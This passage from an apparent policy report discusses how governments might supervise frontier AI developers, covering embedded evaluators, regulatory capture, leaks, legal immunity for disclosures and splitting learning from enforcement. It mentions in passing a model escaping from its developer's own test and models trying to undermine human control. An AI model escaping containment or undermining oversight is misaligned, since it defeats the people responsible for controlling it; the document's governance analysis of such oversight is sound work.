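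Michael Bennett builds on this with a proposal for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which the same staff follow one company closely all year. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett would have AI supervisors first examine how a developer manages risk, then look more deeply at anything that seemed odd, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising test result. They wouldn't need to live near the data centre. Such a team would get to know the company's habits and staff, which is difficult to do with a questionnaire. Fees from the companies could pay for the supervision.

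Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, propose a much lighter system in which a developer would let CAISI try a model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model could help attack important systems, it would tell CISA. CISA's director would then decide whether a major incident was likely soon, and could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare.

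Under the plan, the findings would go to the people at risk, with no penalty for the developer. But the plan would not bar other officials from using the findings. Ball and Frazier argued in early May 2026 that the president probably had no clear power to force developers into a review. They considered the Defense Production Act and two other laws, but not export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

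In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic started doing this voluntarily. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators began work there in October. According to the article, Anthropic can't veto what they publish but kept the right to redact confidential information.

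*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this one of five principles for legislation. The plan would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Officials or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block their release or internal use.

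The November plan leaves open who would receive the most sensitive findings. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that companies should share key information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". An engineer might tell METR about a failing safeguard because METR can't fine anyone. If METR had to pass every such disclosure to a regulator that could block the model, the engineer's lawyers would want to attend the conversation. The FTC's interest in METR shows that officials may demand an evaluator's records even if the evaluator has no duty to report, so the legislation would need to specify when they can.

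### Capture and arbitrary decisions

All of these arrangements put officials or evaluators in regular contact with people who know more and probably earn more. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Bennett concedes that supervisors can't read everything and so also depend on the company to sort and select documents, but replies that every other kind of regulator sees even less.

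Wills's full paper suggests several precautions against capture, which Bennett adopts:

- moving supervisors to another company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised
- asking several companies the same questions
- having another organisation review the supervisors' work

If it takes a year to understand a developer's systems, a supervisor who moves to a new developer every five years spends a fifth of their career learning the basics. Asking several companies the same questions takes less time, and would show a supervisor if one company's answers were unusually vague.

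Private evaluators also have to consider who pays them. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Developers could instead pay into a central fund, like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

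In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei partly concedes this in his November essay, which Stanton quotes as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. That is a good argument for making evaluators compulsory, but it doesn't settle who should choose them.

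Officials can also use their discretion harshly or unpredictably. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's full paper, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. This argument supports accepting discretion in AI regulation, but it doesn't help a company that thinks a particular decision was unfair. Amodei's plan comes closer to helping such a company by requiring a "well-defined administrative process" before the government can block a model.

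A process like this would also affect how candid developers are. A developer that expected written reasons, a chance to reply and a quick appeal could better predict what would happen if it reported a jailbreak than Anthropic could have in June. In an emergency, officials could still order a short suspension immediately and explain it within a few days.

### Leaks and immunity

Every additional person who sees a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak. METR, which holds some of the most sensitive material, reports two security incidents (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

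Bennett proposes that supervisors examine a model's inner workings at the developer's offices, so that they never hold a copy of the weights. Ball and Frazier want CISA to handle developers' information as carefully as it handles security researchers' reports of software flaws, because developers will stop cooperating if their secrets leak. Both ideas are reasonable, though working on-site doesn't limit what officials remember or write in their notes.

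Too much secrecy also has drawbacks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. Researchers still lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to judge which tests work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) replies that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators can publish reasoned conclusions instead. That approach works better for a fact such as how much computing power a company uses than for a new kind of safety test, which other researchers must be able to repeat.

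Most of the proposals offer no immunity for what companies disclose. Critics may worry that such immunity would let a company escape the consequences of serious wrongdoing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Without immunity, developers remain accountable, but their lawyers have reason to be cautious about disclosure.

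In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) had earlier proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. In return, the developers would be protected from damages suits over customers' misuse of their models. On a plain reading, this protection wouldn't cover a model that escaped from the company's own test. Because the protection rewards meeting a standard, a developer that might lose its certificate by admitting a fault could have more reason to hide it.

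One compromise, modeled on the cyber law, is to protect a company's statements but not the conduct they describe. Regulators could still punish a reckless release if they could prove it from other evidence. But when only the company can see the model, there may be no other evidence, and a developer could report its own misconduct just to keep the information from being used against it. NASA's aviation reporting system avoids this problem by not protecting reports of crimes and accidents. An AI law could similarly exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, but it would have to define recklessness narrowly enough that honest engineers didn't fear being accused of it.

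### One body or two

A government that wants both frank answers and credible penalties can divide the work between separate bodies, as the United States does with NASA and the aviation regulator. It can also divide the work between teams within one body, which is roughly what respondents wanted when they asked the UK's FCA to keep its AI testing apart from supervision.

The promise is easier to believe when the people who hear an admission work for a separate body and don't report to the people who issue fines. CAISI can't punish anyone, but it belongs to the department that imposed the June ban, so a developer can't easily rule out that CAISI's findings will lead to a penalty.

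Dividing the work also splits a small group of experts. If the EU had split its 36-person evaluation unit in two, each half would have struggled to keep up with several developers, and the enforcement half would have had to relearn much of what the learning half already knew. Important warnings can also fail to pass from one body to the other, as happened at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

A single body with separate teams for learning and enforcement makes better use of its experts, but it has to show that its penalties aren't based on answers developers gave under protection. The prosecution of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, suggests how difficult that can be. North testified to Congress in 1987 under a promise that prosecutors wouldn't use his testimony or anything derived from it. The prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided broadcasts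 of his testimony. An appeals court still overturned his convictions, because what he told Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

A regulator's learning and enforcement teams would share a workplace and perhaps a director. If the law protected only the answers a developer gave to the learning team, the enforcement team could follow up on leads from them, and keeping the teams separate would matter less, but the developer's lawyers would advise it to say less. If the law also protected anything derived from the answers, one careless conversation between the teams could ruin an enforcement case.

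The choice can depend on the kind of information. Officials learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, which requires little candour from the company, so the regulator could reasonably do this work itself. Reports of near misses and failing safeguards depend far more on what engineers are willing to say. A separate office could receive those reports and be legally required to tell the regulator immediately about any imminent danger. The regulator could then delay the model but could not use the report to fine the company.
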